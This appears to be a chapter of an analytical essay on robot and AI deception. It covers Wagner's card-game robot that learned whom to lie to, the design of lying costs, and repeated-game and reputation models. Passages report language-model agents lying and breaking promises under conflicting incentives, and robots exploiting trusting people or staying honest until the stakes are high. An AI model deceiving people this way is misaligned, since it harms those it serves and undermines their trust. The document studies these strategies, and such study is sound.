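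In one condition, the robot used both partner models and stereotypes. In another, it built a model of each person but carried nothing over to the next person. In the third, it learned nothing and assumed that everyone would challenge half the time. The table gives Wagner's results, the number of caught lies that the scores imply, and the score of a robot that never lies.

| Robot | Lied to frequent challengers | Lied to rare challengers | Lies caught (implied) | Total points |
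|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner models and stereotypes | 25% | 92% | 5 | −160 |
| Partner models only | 50% | 92% | 8 | −220 |
| Neither | 100% | 100% | 12 | −240 |
| Always honest (calculated) | 0% | 0% | 0 | −240 |

The scores are all negative because the person always guessed right. A robot that told the truth every time would have lost 10 points in each of the 24 rounds, or 240 in total. The robot that always lied got the same score, so lying improved the score only when the robot had some basis for choosing whom to lie to.

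The robot that learned nothing was also a poor example of a determined liar, because it always lied only as a result of how its program broke ties. It assumed a 50 percent chance of a challenge, which is the break-even probability, so it calculated that lying and telling the truth were each worth −10.

With partner models alone, the robot scored just 20 points more than the robot that always lied. It told seven fewer lies. Four of those would have been caught and three would have succeeded, so telling the truth saved 20 points in each of the four cases and lost 20 in each of the three.

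Using stereotypes raised the robot's score by 60 points. It told three fewer lies to frequent challengers and was caught three fewer times. Telling the truth scores 20 points more than a caught lie, so this accounts for the whole improvement. A robot that knew each person's type from the start would score about −96 on average, by always lying to people who rarely challenge and never to those who often do.

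Wagner concludes that the robot learned to predict people's behaviour and adjust its decisions. It did, but the test was easy because the schedule fixed how people behaved and the uniform identified their type perfectly. The benefit of stereotyping also rests on three lies in a 24-round game, so the result shows that the method can work, but not how much it would usually help.

Language-model agents may not adjust how often they lie to the chance of being caught. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) studies agents dealing with simulated customers who start with different levels of trust. Among 11 models that lied fairly often, agents that had not been told to lie did so in about 38 percent of the relevant rounds at every level of trust, although trusting customers were less likely to detect a lie. The agents either ignored the chance of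 being caught or could not tell how trusting a customer was.

Like Wagner's robot, a language model can choose the action with the higher payoff without recognizing that it is being dishonest. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that most of the language models tested broke public promises when they gained by it, and their written reasoning showed no sign that they recognized they were breaking a promise. The models may have reasoned in ways they did not write out.

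### Estimating the chance from a few rounds

In the challenge game, lying earns the robot 20 − 40*p* more points per round than telling the truth. How many points it loses by misjudging *p* therefore depends on how far the true value is from the break-even probability of 0.5.

If a person challenges 45 percent of the time, lying earns the robot only 2 points more per round than telling the truth. The robot would need roughly 400 rounds to distinguish this person reliably from someone who challenges half the time, so it will often choose wrongly, but it loses little by doing so. If the person challenges 80 percent of the time, lying earns 12 points less per round than telling the truth. The robot can usually discover this quickly, because after five rounds there is only about a 6 percent chance that such a person has challenged fewer than half of the announcements.

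Rare but severe punishments are harder to learn about. If the penalty in the challenge game rose from 20 points to 2,000, the break-even probability would fall to about 1 percent. A robot playing with someone who challenges one announcement in 50 should then tell the truth. But there is an 89 percent chance that the person won't challenge at all in the first six rounds. A robot that relies only on what it has observed would then put the chance of a challenge at zero and keep lying, even though each lie earns it about 20 points less on average than the truth would.

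This is a problem for anyone applying Becker's cheap policy of few checks and heavy fines to a robot that learns from experience. The designer could tell the robot the true probability or start it with a cautious estimate that falls slowly. Laske expected people to also become bolder after many rounds with a 5 percent chance of an audit, but they did not, perhaps because she had told them the probability at the start.

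Wagner's schedule also made *p* unusually easy to learn. It set the challenges regardless of what the robot announced, so the robot could learn as much about *p* from an honest round as from a lie. In ordinary life, people challenge statements they have reason to doubt. Wagner's participants knew the colour of the card, so if they had been free to choose, they could have challenged every lie and no honest announcement, making the chance of catching a lie 100 percent.

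Even someone who didn't know the colour would have little reason to dispute being told that the guess was right, so the robot would learn almost nothing about *p* by telling the truth. If it overestimated the risk at first, it might stay honest indefinitely, because it would never tell the lie that could correct its estimate. It would have to tell some lies to learn how a person treats them, and risk the penalty each time.

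### Partners who adapt

A partner model built from past behaviour is useful only while the person keeps behaving the same way. Wagner's earlier learning method explicitly assumes that they will. But people have good reason to challenge the robot more often if they keep catching it in lies, and less often if their accusations keep proving false.

When both sides adapt, game theory predicts that the robot will lie just often enough that the person does equally well, on average, by accepting or challenging its announcements. In the first outcome matrix, the person loses 10 points by accepting a lie, gains 20 by exposing one, and loses 5 by challenging an honest announcement, so this rate is one lie in seven announcements. If the robot lies more often, the person should always challenge, and the robot should then stop lying. If it lies less often, the person should never challenge, and the robot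 should then lie every time.

Play is therefore stable only if the robot lies one time in seven and the person challenges one time in three, which is the robot's break-even probability. Doubling the robot's penalty from 20 points to 40 lowers the break-even probability to one fifth, so the person can challenge less often. The robot still lies one time in seven, because that figure depends only on the person's payoffs.

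*Would I lie to you?* (Cardak, Neelim and colleagues, 2017) similarly predicts that, in equilibrium, penalties should have no effect on what an expert does when advising a client. Such predictions assume that both sides understand the game and respond perfectly. Laske's fines did reduce lying, but her receivers did not know the payoffs and could not order an audit, so they had no way to become less vigilant when the fine went up.

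Real people learn from being tricked. Ayub, Morales and Banerjee (2019), in *Using Markov Decision Process to Model Deception*, argue that Wagner and Arkin's hide-and-seek method would not work on humans, because humans remember what happened before. They had 60 students watch a simulated robot move towards one of two targets and predict, over 20 rounds, which one it would reach. The robot could head for the wrong target first, zigzag between the two, stay midway between them, or go straight to its goal.

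The program chose among these movements at random for half of the students. For the rest, it was less likely to repeat recent movements, and this version was more deceptive. The robot sometimes went straight to its goal because an honest movement could mislead people who had come to expect a trick.

The experiment concerned movement, and the students could not punish the robot. Still, it suggests that a robot facing attentive people should not act on a single estimate of *p* every round. If it lied whenever the estimate fell below the break-even probability, people could learn its pattern and challenge it when it was lying.

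### Judging people by appearance

Stereotypes help the robot only if people who look alike also behave alike. Wagner guaranteed this in the challenge game by assigning the uniforms. In an earlier simulation, he examined what happens when the robot's first examples are misleading.

In that simulation, the robot had to match the tool its partner was about to pick. It met 15 partners and played 15 rounds with each. Two looked like firefighters but consistently chose tools that had nothing to do with firefighting. If the robot met them second and third, its score with the next partner was about 5 correct choices out of 15, compared with nearly 15 before. With the last partner, its score was still below 10. If the robot met the same two partners twelfth and thirteenth, its score was back above 11 with the next partner.

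Random mistakes did far less harm. Even when the robot misread half of its partners' actions, its performance suffered only while the mistakes were happening. Random errors do not bias the robot toward any particular conclusion, whereas a partner who consistently behaves unlike others of the same appearance teaches it a false rule.

A lying robot could go wrong in the same way. If the first person it met in an orange uniform rarely challenged its claims, the robot would begin by lying to the next person in orange, who might challenge nearly everything. With only four partners, as in the challenge game, one atypical person would be half of the evidence about a type.

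The features in Wagner's simulation included skin colour, gender, age, body type and uniforms. In an interview for Inverse's *Georgia Tech's Stereotyping Robot Is the Future of AI, Not Racism*, he acknowledges that "stereotyping" has negative associations and says he means forming categories of people and using them to predict a person's characteristics. One of his examples is a robot that knocks on doors to evacuate a building and may find a small child or a 95-year-old. Adapting its instructions to the person's age could save lives.

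Using the same method to choose whom to lie to is harder to defend. The robot lied in 92 percent of its rounds with people who rarely challenged it, so it misled the most trusting people most. If older people tended to challenge it less, it would learn to lie to older people, including those who would have challenged it.

The categories may also be wrong. In *Check Your Stereotypes at the Door*, Rea, Wang and Young (2015) tested common gender stereotypes about how people interact with robots, such as the belief that men are more engaged. They found no support for many of these stereotypes and concluded that any such effects may be small. A robot that starts with its designer's assumptions about who is gullible may therefore do worse than one that treats all strangers alike.

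### Lies that nobody can check

The expected-value rule also requires that someone can establish the truth. A challenge in the card game works because somebody can turn over the card. If the card stayed hidden, the person could object but could not prove the announcement false, so the robot could lie without risking the penalty.

*Truth and Deception* (2026) analyses an extreme case of this, in which the enforcer never learns the facts and can examine only the report and the language used. The enforcer then can't distinguish deliberate distortion from ordinary imprecision in the language. Because a sender can mislead the receiver without changing anything the enforcer can measure, a penalty for deception has no effect in equilibrium, and only a lying cost restrains the sender.

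## What changes when lying itself has a cost

A lying cost is an amount *c* that a designer subtracts from the robot's utility for every lie, even if the card stays hidden and nobody can expose the lie.

Wagner says he will test "a cost for lying" but penalizes only lies that are caught. The effect of a cost on lying itself is easy to calculate for his game, though.

### The challenge game with a lying cost

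In the challenge game, the robot gains 10 points for a successful lie, loses 30 for a caught one and loses 10 for telling the truth. If the person challenges with probability *p*, a lie is worth

(1 − *p*) × 10 + *p* × (−30) − *c* = 10 − 40*p* − *c*.

Setting this equal to −10, the value of the truth, gives the break-even probability:

*p* = (20 − *c*) / 40.

Without a lying cost, this is 0.5, as before. A lying cost of 10 lowers it to 0.25, and a cost of 20 lowers it to zero. The robot then gains nothing by lying, even to someone who believes everything it says, because the cost cancels the 20 points that a successful lie earns over the truth.

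A larger penalty also lowers the break-even probability, but it can never bring it to zero. The table compares the two methods.

| Break-even probability | Penalty needed, with no lying cost | Lying cost needed, with the 20-point penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 60 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 380 | 18 |
| 0.01 | 1,980 | 19.6 |
| 0 | no penalty is large enough | 20 |

Wagner's partners challenged either 20 or 80 percent of the time. A robot that knew these rates would have stayed honest with both types of partner if its lying cost had been above 12. It would have scored −240 over the 24 rounds, whereas Wagner's best robot scored −160. The lying cost affects the robot's choices but isn't counted in its score, so whoever installs it has to accept a lower score in exchange for honesty.

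A lying cost that is too small may not reduce lying if people adapt by challenging less often. In the first outcome matrix, where a successful lie gains the robot 10 points and a caught lie loses it 20, play was stable when the robot lied one time in seven and the person challenged one time in three. With a lying cost of 5, the person needs to challenge only one time in six to deter more frequent lying. The robot still lies one time in seven, just as it does when the penalty for a caught lie is larger. Once the cost exceeds 10, lying leaves the robot worse off even if nobody challenges, so the robot stops lying and the person can stop checking.

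### Why the robot has to recognise its own lies

A penalty on caught lies gives the robot a reason to avoid being caught, and telling the truth is only one way to do that. In the challenge game, a robot that learns from its score can gain 24 points per lie by lowering the chance of a challenge from 80 to 20 percent, either by finding more trusting people or by telling lies that are harder to notice.

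Hiding a lie better doesn't reduce the lying cost. If *c* is below 20, the robot still has some incentive to hide its lies, because a caught lie doesn't earn the 10 points. Above 20, lying isn't worthwhile even if the lie is perfectly hidden.

However, a lying cost is harder to build than a penalty. The robot can apply a penalty just by registering that the person has turned over the card and exposed the lie, but to apply a lying cost it has to identify the lie even when nobody else does. Wagner's robot, which had no concept of a lie, could not do this.

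In the card game, the designer could add the missing step with a few lines of code. The program would store the colour the camera registered, compare it with the colour the robot is about to announce, and subtract *c* if they differ. It would rightly subtract nothing if the robot had honestly misread the card.

Outside the card game, a robot may have no record to compare with what it says. For example, a robot that praises a meal probably has no stored opinion of it. The comparison would also miss palters, which are true but misleading statements, because they match the robot's records.

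If the program detects only half of the robot's lies, a lying cost of 20 points averages out at 10. Before that cost is subtracted, lying to someone who challenges 20 percent of the time earns 12 points more than telling the truth, so the robot will lie to that person again. It can also score higher by learning which lies the program misses. The lying cost has then become another penalty for being caught, in this case by the program.

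This is a serious difficulty for language models, because nobody can look up their beliefs directly. The method Ren and colleagues used could serve as a check. It compares what a model says under pressure with its answers to neutral questions. But it works only when the neutral answers are stable, and it would miss a model that had learned to give the same false answer both times.

### Which lies a cost stops

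A lying cost can stop harmless lies without stopping harmful ones. For example, a robot might value the person's points at a quarter of its own (*w* = 0.25). It can tell the truth, which gives both sides 0 points, or tell one of three lies.

A polite lie gives the robot and the person 20 points each, so it is worth 20 + 5 = 25 to the robot. A white lie gives 20 points to the person only, so it is worth 5 to the robot. A deceptive lie gives the robot 20 points and takes 20 from the person, so it is worth 20 − 5 = 15 to the robot.

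The designer could subtract a flat 10 points for any lie, or an amount that depends on harm, such as *k* points for every point the person loses. The last column of the table uses *k* = 1.

| Lie | Points (robot, person) | Value with no cost | Value with a flat cost of 10 | Value with a harm-based cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | +20, +20 | 25 | 15 | 25 |
| White | 0, +20 | 5 | −5 | 5 |
| Deceptive | +20, −20 | 15 | 5 | −5 |

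The flat cost stops the white lie, which would have pleased the person and gained the robot nothing. The deceptive lie is still worth 5, so the robot tells it. Raising the flat cost enough to stop the deceptive lie would still stop the white lie, because the white lie is worth less to the robot.

The harm-based cost penalizes only the deceptive lie, which is presumably what most designers would want. That lie is worth 15 − 20*k*, which is negative once *k* exceeds 0.75. The other two lies keep their full value because the person loses nothing from them.

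Making the robot care more about the person would discourage the deceptive lie but give the robot a much stronger reason to tell white lies. With a weight *w* above 1, the deceptive lie would have a negative value, but the value of the white lie would rise from 5 to more than 20.

Even with a harm-based cost, a robot will still tell some harmful lies. If the robot gains *g* points from a lie and the person loses *h*, the robot will tell it unless *k* is greater than *g*/*h* − *w*. If the robot gains 20 and the person loses only 5, this threshold is 3.75. A robot with *k* = 1 would tell that lie to one person after another, even though the small losses add up.

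The robot also needs information about what the person stands to lose. Suppose it tells a patient that a badly performed exercise looks fine. If its outcome matrix includes the patient's pleasure but not the injury that may follow, the robot will treat the lie as harmless. A flat cost on lying is cruder but harder to get wrong, because the robot only has to recognise the lie.

### Costs that grow with the size of the lie

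A robot lying about whether a card is red or black can't choose how big the lie is, but a robot reporting a number can exaggerate a little or a lot. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) analyses a sender who wants the receiver to believe a quantity is higher than it is, but bears a cost for misrepresenting it.

Zhang and Zhu (2018), in *A Game-Theoretic Foundation of Deception*, give a formula for a similar game. They have cybersecurity in mind, for example an attacker who sends false GPS positions to a drone. The sender tries to minimise

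(*a* − (*t* + *b*))² + *k* × (*r* − *t*)².

Here *t* is the true value, *r* is the value the sender reports, and *a* is the value the receiver acts on. The sender wants *a* to be higher than the truth by an amount *b*. The first term is the sender's loss when the receiver doesn't act on the value the sender wants. The second term is the lying cost, and *k* sets its weight. Because the formula squares the exaggeration, a lie twice as large has four times the lying cost.

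Suppose a therapy robot scores a patient's exercises out of 100 and, to encourage the patient, aims to make them believe the score is 10 points higher than it is. A trusting patient believes the reported score, so *a* equals *r*. The robot then does best to exaggerate by *b*/(1 + *k*), which is 5 points if *k* is 1 and 2 points if *k* is 4.

A heavier cost makes this lie smaller but never eliminates it, because a very small exaggeration costs almost nothing. A flat cost may instead stop the robot from lying at all, but if it doesn't, the robot will exaggerate by the full 10 points, because a bigger lie costs no more than a small one.

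A patient who expects exaggeration will discount the robot's report. If the patient subtracts *d* points from every score, the robot's best exaggeration rises to (*b* + *d*)/(1 + *k*). The two sides are in balance when the robot adds *b*/*k* points and the patient subtracts the same amount. With *k* = 1, that amount is 10 points.

Because the patient is suspicious, the robot now exaggerates by 10 points instead of 5. The patient now learns the true score, so the robot bears the cost of lying without deceiving anyone. It would still do worse by being honest, because the patient would take an honest report of 60 to mean 50.

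This breaks down near the top of the scale. A robot that adds 10 points can't add them all to a true score of 95, so the best scores bunch together at the highest reports. Kartik proves that some bunching remains however high the cost of lying is. Zhang and Zhu call part of the range "undeceivable" because the receiver can work out the truth there from the false report. In the "deceivable" part, the receiver knows only that the truth lies within an interval.

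There is some evidence that people behave as Kartik's model predicts. De Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011) let senders use cheap talk (free, non-binding messages) or burn money to make a message more credible. Senders preferred the free messages. When the two sides' interests diverged further, cheap talk tended to break down and senders with high values began to burn money. Kartik's model fitted the results better than the alternatives.

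### What lying seems to cost people

If lying itself had no cost for people, they would lie whenever it paid and nobody could find out. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008) tested this by having people roll a die in private and report the result, which determined their pay. The researchers couldn't tell whether any one person had lied, but they could estimate how common lying was by comparing all the reports with what fair dice would produce. About 39 percent of people seemed to be honest. Only about 20 percent lied as much as they could, and another 20 percent lied without claiming the highest payment.

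Flat costs of different sizes could explain the honest people and the full liars. People whose cost of lying exceeds the prize tell the truth, and the others claim the maximum. A flat cost can't explain the partial liars, because a bigger lie would have earned them more at the same cost.

People may tell partial lies because the cost of lying grows with the size of the lie. *The moral cost of lying* (2020) cites experiments by Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel (2018) as evidence for such a cost. But partial liars may also want to look honest, since claiming the top prize invites suspicion. *On Lies and Hard Truths* (Behnk and Reuben, 2021) reviews several studies that support this explanation, including a model in which people who care about their reputation avoid claiming the maximum.

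The difference matters to anyone who wants to copy human honesty in a robot. If people hold back because large lies feel worse, a designer can imitate them by making the cost of a lie depend on its size. If they hold back because of what others will think, the nearest equivalent is a cost for arousing suspicion, which would teach a robot to keep its lies plausible.

The harm a lie does also seems to matter. In Gneezy's (2005) *Deception*, a sender knew which of two options paid the sender more and which paid the receiver more. The receiver chose between them, knowing only what the sender's message said. Other participants chose between the same payoffs themselves, without sending a message. People took the selfish option less often when they had to lie to get it, which suggests that lying carried a cost beyond that of harming someone. Gneezy describes liars as selfish but sensitive to the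 loss they impose on the other person.

Behnk and Reuben doubted that this comparison isolated the effect of lying, because a person who chooses directly is solely responsible for the result, while a sender can blame the receiver for following the message. They therefore compared lies with what they call hard truths, which are messages that accurately state how little the receiver will earn. In both cases, the receiver chooses after getting the sender's message.

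The receivers chose among ten lettered options, and only the sender knew which letter stood for which payoff. One option paid both players €10, another paid the receiver €3 and the sender up to €17, and the other eight paid the receiver nothing and the sender €4. The sender could recommend either the €10 option or the €3 option. In one version, a sender who recommended the €3 option had to misrepresent it, and in the other, the sender had to say truthfully that it paid €3.

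The researchers lowered the sender's payment for the selfish option step by step until the sender switched to the fair one. This measured how much extra money each sender needed to treat the receiver badly. Among 114 senders, the average was €3.36 when the selfish message was a lie and €4.34 when it was a hard truth. Lying made people more willing to be unfair, contrary to what Gneezy's results would suggest.

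The difference was largest, at €1.55, when senders handed over the message in person and receivers knew which payoffs were available. A sender who delivers an unwelcome truth then has to face someone who immediately sees the unfairness, while a liar can leave before the receiver finds out. The difference was €0.77 with anonymous messages and €0.57 with personal delivery to receivers who didn't know the payoffs. Either smaller difference could be due to chance. Each version of the experiment had only about 19 senders, so even the largest difference needs confirmation.

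The senders expected about the same share of receivers to follow a lie as a hard truth, so different expectations don't explain the result. In these games, any cost of lying was apparently smaller than the discomfort of being openly unfair, though the result doesn't prove that people have no such cost.

A robot's designer can set the cost of lying and the cost of harm separately. In this game, a robot with a high lying cost and no concern for the receiver would send the hard truth. A receiver who followed the message would still end up with €3, but would know this amount when choosing.

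### A robot's promise and the partner's belief

A lying cost can benefit the robot if people know about it, because they then have a reason to believe the robot. Cominelli, Feri and colleagues studied this in *Promises and trust in human–robot interaction* (2021), using a game in which a person decides whether to trust a partner.

The person first chooses "In" or "Out". If the person chooses Out, both players get €5. If the person chooses In, the partner decides whether to roll a die. A partner who doesn't roll gets €14 and leaves the person with nothing. A partner who rolls gets €10, and the person has a five-in-six chance of getting €12 and otherwise gets nothing. A person who ends up with nothing can't tell whether the partner was selfish or the roll was unlucky.

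Before the person chooses, the partner sends a message. Some messages contain a promise, such as "I will roll the dice", and others don't, such as "Good luck!" Without a lying cost, a promise makes no difference. The partner won't roll, because not rolling pays the partner €14 and rolling pays €10, so a person who foresees this chooses Out.

Cominelli and colleagues add a lying cost *c*, which the partner bears for breaking a promise. Not rolling is then worth €14 − *c* to the partner, who keeps the promise only if *c* is more than €4. The person can't observe *c* and has to guess. Rolling gives the person €10 on average, compared with €5 from choosing Out, so a person who cares only about average earnings should trust the promise if *c* is more likely than not to exceed €4.

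The researchers reasoned that people associate an aversion to lying with humans and so might expect it more from a robot that seems human. They tested 162 participants at the University of Pisa. Some played with FACE, a robot with a realistic female face, some with a talking computer box, and others with the actress who had recorded the voice for both machines. She wore the robot's hair and clothes and kept her face still.

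After playing, the participants rated how human their partner seemed. The table shows how many chose In, split by whether they gave a low or high rating.

| Partner | Low rating, no promise | Low rating, promise | High rating, no promise | High rating, promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACE | 67% of 12 | 73% of 15 | 85% of 13 | 100% of 10 |
| Actress | 55% of 11 | 37% of 8 | 53% of 15 | 86% of 14 |
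| Computer box | 71% of 21 | 79% of 19 | 80% of 10 | 79% of 14 |

When the researchers pooled everyone who faced the same partner, a promise made no significant difference for any of the three partners. They conclude that a promise from the robot increased trust only among people who saw the robot as very similar to a human. They found a similar pattern with the actress but not with the computer box.

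The evidence about the robot is weak. Among those who gave FACE a high rating, 11 of 13 trusted it without a promise and 10 of 10 trusted it with one, so the result depends on two people who chose Out. If the promise had no effect, both would be in the group without a promise by chance about 31 percent of the time. The result for the actress is somewhat stronger, with 8 of 15 trusting her without a promise and 12 of 14 with one.

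The order of events is another reason for doubt. People rated their partner after deciding whether to trust it, so the decision may have influenced the rating. Someone who had just believed a robot might describe it as more human.

Lying costs also can't explain how much people trusted the machines to begin with. In the researchers' model, nobody should choose In after an empty message, but about three quarters of the people who heard one from FACE or the computer box chose it. Overall, 80 percent trusted FACE, 77 percent trusted the box and only 60 percent trusted the actress. Cominelli and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions had "dehumanized" her somewhat.

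Participants also wore wristbands that recorded their pulse and how much they sweated. FACE aroused stronger reactions than the box, especially in people who rated it as humanlike. The strength of the reaction did not correlate significantly with the choice to trust, and the measurements could not distinguish fear from excitement.

FACE had no lying cost. It decided whether to roll according to a simulated mood, which started neutral and changed with the person's behaviour. It rolled in a good mood, didn't roll in a bad one and chose at random if its mood was still neutral. Its promise played no part in the decision, so anyone who trusted FACE because they expected it to dislike lying was mistaken.

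In a single game like this, a lying cost builds trust only if the partner believes that the robot has one. A dishonest robot can benefit if people wrongly believe that it has one. A humanlike face may encourage that belief without making the robot any more honest. A designer who wants people's trust to be justified would have to give them better evidence, for example by letting independent experts inspect the program.

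### When costlier deception does better

The calculations so far involve one robot and one person, where a higher cost of lying always makes lying less attractive. In a population where successful strategies spread, the outcome also depends on which other strategies are present.

*Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) models a population in which some individuals bear a cost for greater mental sophistication, which sometimes lets them deceive simpler opponents. The effective cost of deception is the cost of sophistication divided by the chance of deceiving the simplest opponents. If sophistication costs 2 points and works half the time, the effective cost is 4 points.

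Heller and Mohlin show that, under fairly mild conditions, a population can sustain the outcome with the highest total payoff only if the gain from deviating is smaller than this effective cost. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, two cooperating players get 8 points each, and a player who betrays a cooperator gets 12. The gain from betrayal is 4 points, so cooperation is stable only if the effective cost of deception is above 4.

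Szolnoki and Perc (2014), in *Costly hide and seek pays*, found an exception. They simulated a population on a grid in which each player plays a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours and tends to copy those who score better. In the milder version of the game, two cooperators earn 1 point each. A player who defects against a cooperator earns 1.3, and the cooperator loses 0.3.

The grid contains three types of player. Cooperators try to identify defectors and refuse to cooperate with them. Open defectors don't hide. Disguised defectors lose a fixed amount of payoff in every encounter to pass as cooperators, and the disguise always works. Like a lying cost, this loss doesn't depend on being caught, but it comes from the disguise itself, not from a reluctance to deceive.

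When cooperators can identify every open defector, the three types replace one another in a cycle across the grid. Cooperators replace open defectors, whom they refuse to help. Disguised defectors replace cooperators by exploiting them. Open defectors replace disguised ones because they don't lose payoff to a disguise that has no effect on other defectors.

In this situation, raising the cost of the disguise can increase the number of disguised defectors. This is probably because they spread more slowly among the cooperators, leaving more cooperators to drive out the open defectors. Losing these main rivals helps the disguised defectors more than the higher cost hurts them. Once the open defectors have died out, raising the cost further reduces the number of disguised defectors. Above a cost of about 0.4, only cooperators survive.

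The players' positions on the grid also affect whether disguised defectors survive. If everyone could meet everyone else, a disguise that cost more than 0.3, the extra profit from exploiting a cooperator, would leave disguised defectors worse off than cooperators. On the grid, they can survive at somewhat higher costs.

A designer who sets the lying cost of a single robot has little reason to worry about this result. It could matter if many competing programs dealt with one another and people kept copying the most successful ones, because a moderate cost might then eliminate the crude cheats and let the subtle ones take over. But the effect depends on a disguise that never fails. Szolnoki and Perc point out that if cooperators could sometimes see through the disguise, its cost would always be a disadvantage.

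## What changes when the game is repeated

When the robot and the person keep playing, a robot caught lying can be penalized and also lose the person's trust, which can leave it with fewer points in later rounds.

### Future losses as a punishment

Suppose that a caught lie costs the robot *L* points in every later round. Future points may count for less than present ones, because the game might end first or because the designer cares more about the present. The discount factor *d*, a number between 0 and 1, measures this. A point is worth *d* if it comes one round later, *d*² if it comes two rounds later, and so on. The later losses therefore add up to

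*L* × (*d* + *d*² + *d*³ + …) = *L* × *d*/(1 − *d*).

The robot faces these losses only if the person catches the lie, which happens with probability *p*. A single lie pays only if

immediate expected gain > *p* × *L* × *d*/(1 − *d*).

The immediate expected gain comes from the one-round rule and already includes any penalty. In Wagner's challenge game, lying to someone who challenges 20 percent of announcements earns the robot 12 points more than telling the truth. If *L* is 5, then *p* × *L* is 1, and lying is better for the robot only if *d*/(1 − *d*) is below 12. Lying and honesty are equally good when the discount factor *d* is 12/13, or about 0.92, and honesty is better when *d* is higher.

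If *d* is the chance that another round follows, the average number of rounds still to come is *d*/(1 − *d*). This robot should therefore be honest if it expects more than 12 further rounds. Wagner's NAO played only six rounds with each person, too few for a loss of 5 points a round to deter it from lying.

The same threshold applies to a robot that plans to lie in every round until someone catches it. Until then, it faces the same choice in every round, so repeated lying is worth the risk only if a single lie is.

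When the person is more suspicious, the immediate gain from a lie is smaller and the expected later loss is larger. The table shows the combined effect in the challenge game when *L* is 5.

| Chance of a challenge | Immediate gain from lying | Expected loss in each later round | Honesty pays if *d* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 | 0.5 | 0.97 |
| 20% | 12 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 30% | 8 | 1.5 | 0.84 |
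| 40% | 4 | 2 | 0.67 |

These figures assume that the person never forgives the robot. If trust returns, the losses stop. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a 20 percent chance of a challenge, the person would have to stay suspicious for at least 20 rounds for the robot's expected loss from the lie to exceed its expected gain.

For future rounds to deter lying, an honest robot must also gain something by being believed, as a therapy robot does when patients follow its advice. In Wagner's game, a robot that tells the truth loses 10 points a round whether or not the person believes it. A person who stopped trusting the robot could therefore deprive it only of the points it would gain from further lies, which gives it no reason to be honest now.

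### When the robot knows which round is last

In the last round, the robot has no later points to lose, so the one-round rule applies again and the robot will lie to anyone who rarely challenges it.

A robot that plans ahead will start lying somewhat earlier. Suppose the person challenges 20 percent of announcements until they catch a lie. After that, the robot loses 5 points a round and can no longer profit by lying. If all rounds count equally, the robot does best by telling the truth until six rounds remain and then lying in every round until the person catches it.

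With seven rounds remaining, a lie would still gain the robot 12 points immediately. But if the person caught it, the robot would lose 30 points through distrust and about 33 more it could have expected to gain from later lies. With a 20 percent chance of losing about 63 points, the expected loss is about 12.5 points, slightly more than the gain, so the robot should wait.

A person who understood this plan would stop believing the robot when six rounds remained. The robot would then have no trust to protect in the round before that, so it would lie in that round too, and the person should distrust it there as well. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, applies to every earlier round. If both sides reason this way and know when the game will end, future rounds do not deter lying.

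The argument starts from the last round, so it fails if nobody knows which round is last. This is one reason experimenters often don't tell players how long a game will last. The argument can also fail if the person isn't sure what kind of robot they are facing.

### Liars who start out honest

Joel Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) analyses a receiver who doesn't know whether an informed sender is a friend, who wants the receiver to do well, or an enemy, who has the opposite interests. A lie reveals the enemy and ends its credibility, so an enemy can gain by telling the truth while little is at stake, which keeps the receiver thinking it may be a friend, and then lying when the stakes are high.

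This makes a record of honesty hard to interpret. Suppose a person thinks a robot is equally likely to be always honest or a liar. If a liar would lie in half of all rounds, four true statements raise the probability that the robot is honest from 50 to 94 percent. But if a liar would tell the truth until an important round, either kind of robot would make those four true statements, so the probability should stay at 50 percent.

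In *A Theory of Deception* (2010), David Ettinger and Philippe Jehiel argue that many people overlook this difference. In their model, some receivers know how honest each type of sender is on average, but not how that honesty varies from one situation to another. These receivers treat early true statements as evidence that the sender is honest in general, which a patient liar can exploit.

Ettinger and Jehiel later tested the idea in *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust* (2021). A sender and a receiver played 20 rounds, and the fifth round counted for more than the others. Some senders always told the truth, while others gained by misleading the receiver. About a quarter of the time, the senders with a reason to mislead told the truth in the first four rounds and lied in the fifth. This strategy earned more than the others people used, because most receivers who had not yet seen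 a lie were no more careful in the fifth round than before.

Robots can also hide their intentions through movement. *Dynamic Games of Asymmetric Information for Deceptive Autonomous Vehicles* (Huang and Zhu, 2019) models a chase in which one robot secretly chooses a target and a second robot tries to intercept the first. The pursuer accounts for possible deception and updates its beliefs after every movement. In simulations, these updates greatly reduced the effect of a false initial belief.

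The pursuer could deceive its opponent in return by hiding how well it could manoeuvre, but this didn't always help. A clumsy pursuer could gain by passing for an agile one, while an agile pursuer did not gain by passing for a clumsy one.

### Robots that announce their plans

A person who doesn't know that a robot will punish bad behaviour has no reason to fear punishment. In *Learning to Interact with a Human Partner*, Oudah, Babushkin and colleagues (2015) examined whether a robot could get better results by announcing its plans. They used a learning algorithm that switches between ready-made strategies according to how well each one performs.

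One of their two games was a maze with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperated, each got 16 points. If only one took a shortcut, that player got 22 and the other got 0. If both tried to, each got 7. A player who took advantage of a cooperative partner therefore gained 6 extra points once, but could get 9 fewer in every later round if the partner stopped cooperating for good.

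The players could see each other's moves, so *p* was 1. By the rule for repeated games, cooperation is worthwhile whenever *d* is above 0.4. The game lasted 54 rounds, though the players didn't know this, so the incentive to cooperate was strong. Even so, only 3 of 12 pairs of people who couldn't communicate ended up cooperating.

In a second study, a NAO robot spoke for the algorithm. In one version, it only commented on what had happened, sometimes with insults. In the other, it also proposed cooperation, threatened to punish the person for refusing, and said it forgave them after punishing them. The table shows how many of the 12 pairings in each condition reached the best shared outcome in the maze game and in a second game about dividing blocks. Oudah and colleagues apparently split some cases between two outcomes.

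| The person's partner | Maze game | Block game |
|---|---|---|
| Another person, no talking | 3 | 2 |
| Another person, talking allowed | 12 | 7 |
| Silent algorithm | 5 | 1.5 |
| NAO that only commented | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| NAO that commented and announced plans | 9.5 | 9 |

Comments alone made little difference in the maze game, but announcing plans nearly doubled the number of successful pairings. The NAO robot was present in both versions, so its presence alone doesn't explain the improvement. With only 12 people per condition, the size of the effect is uncertain. The robot ignored everything the person said.

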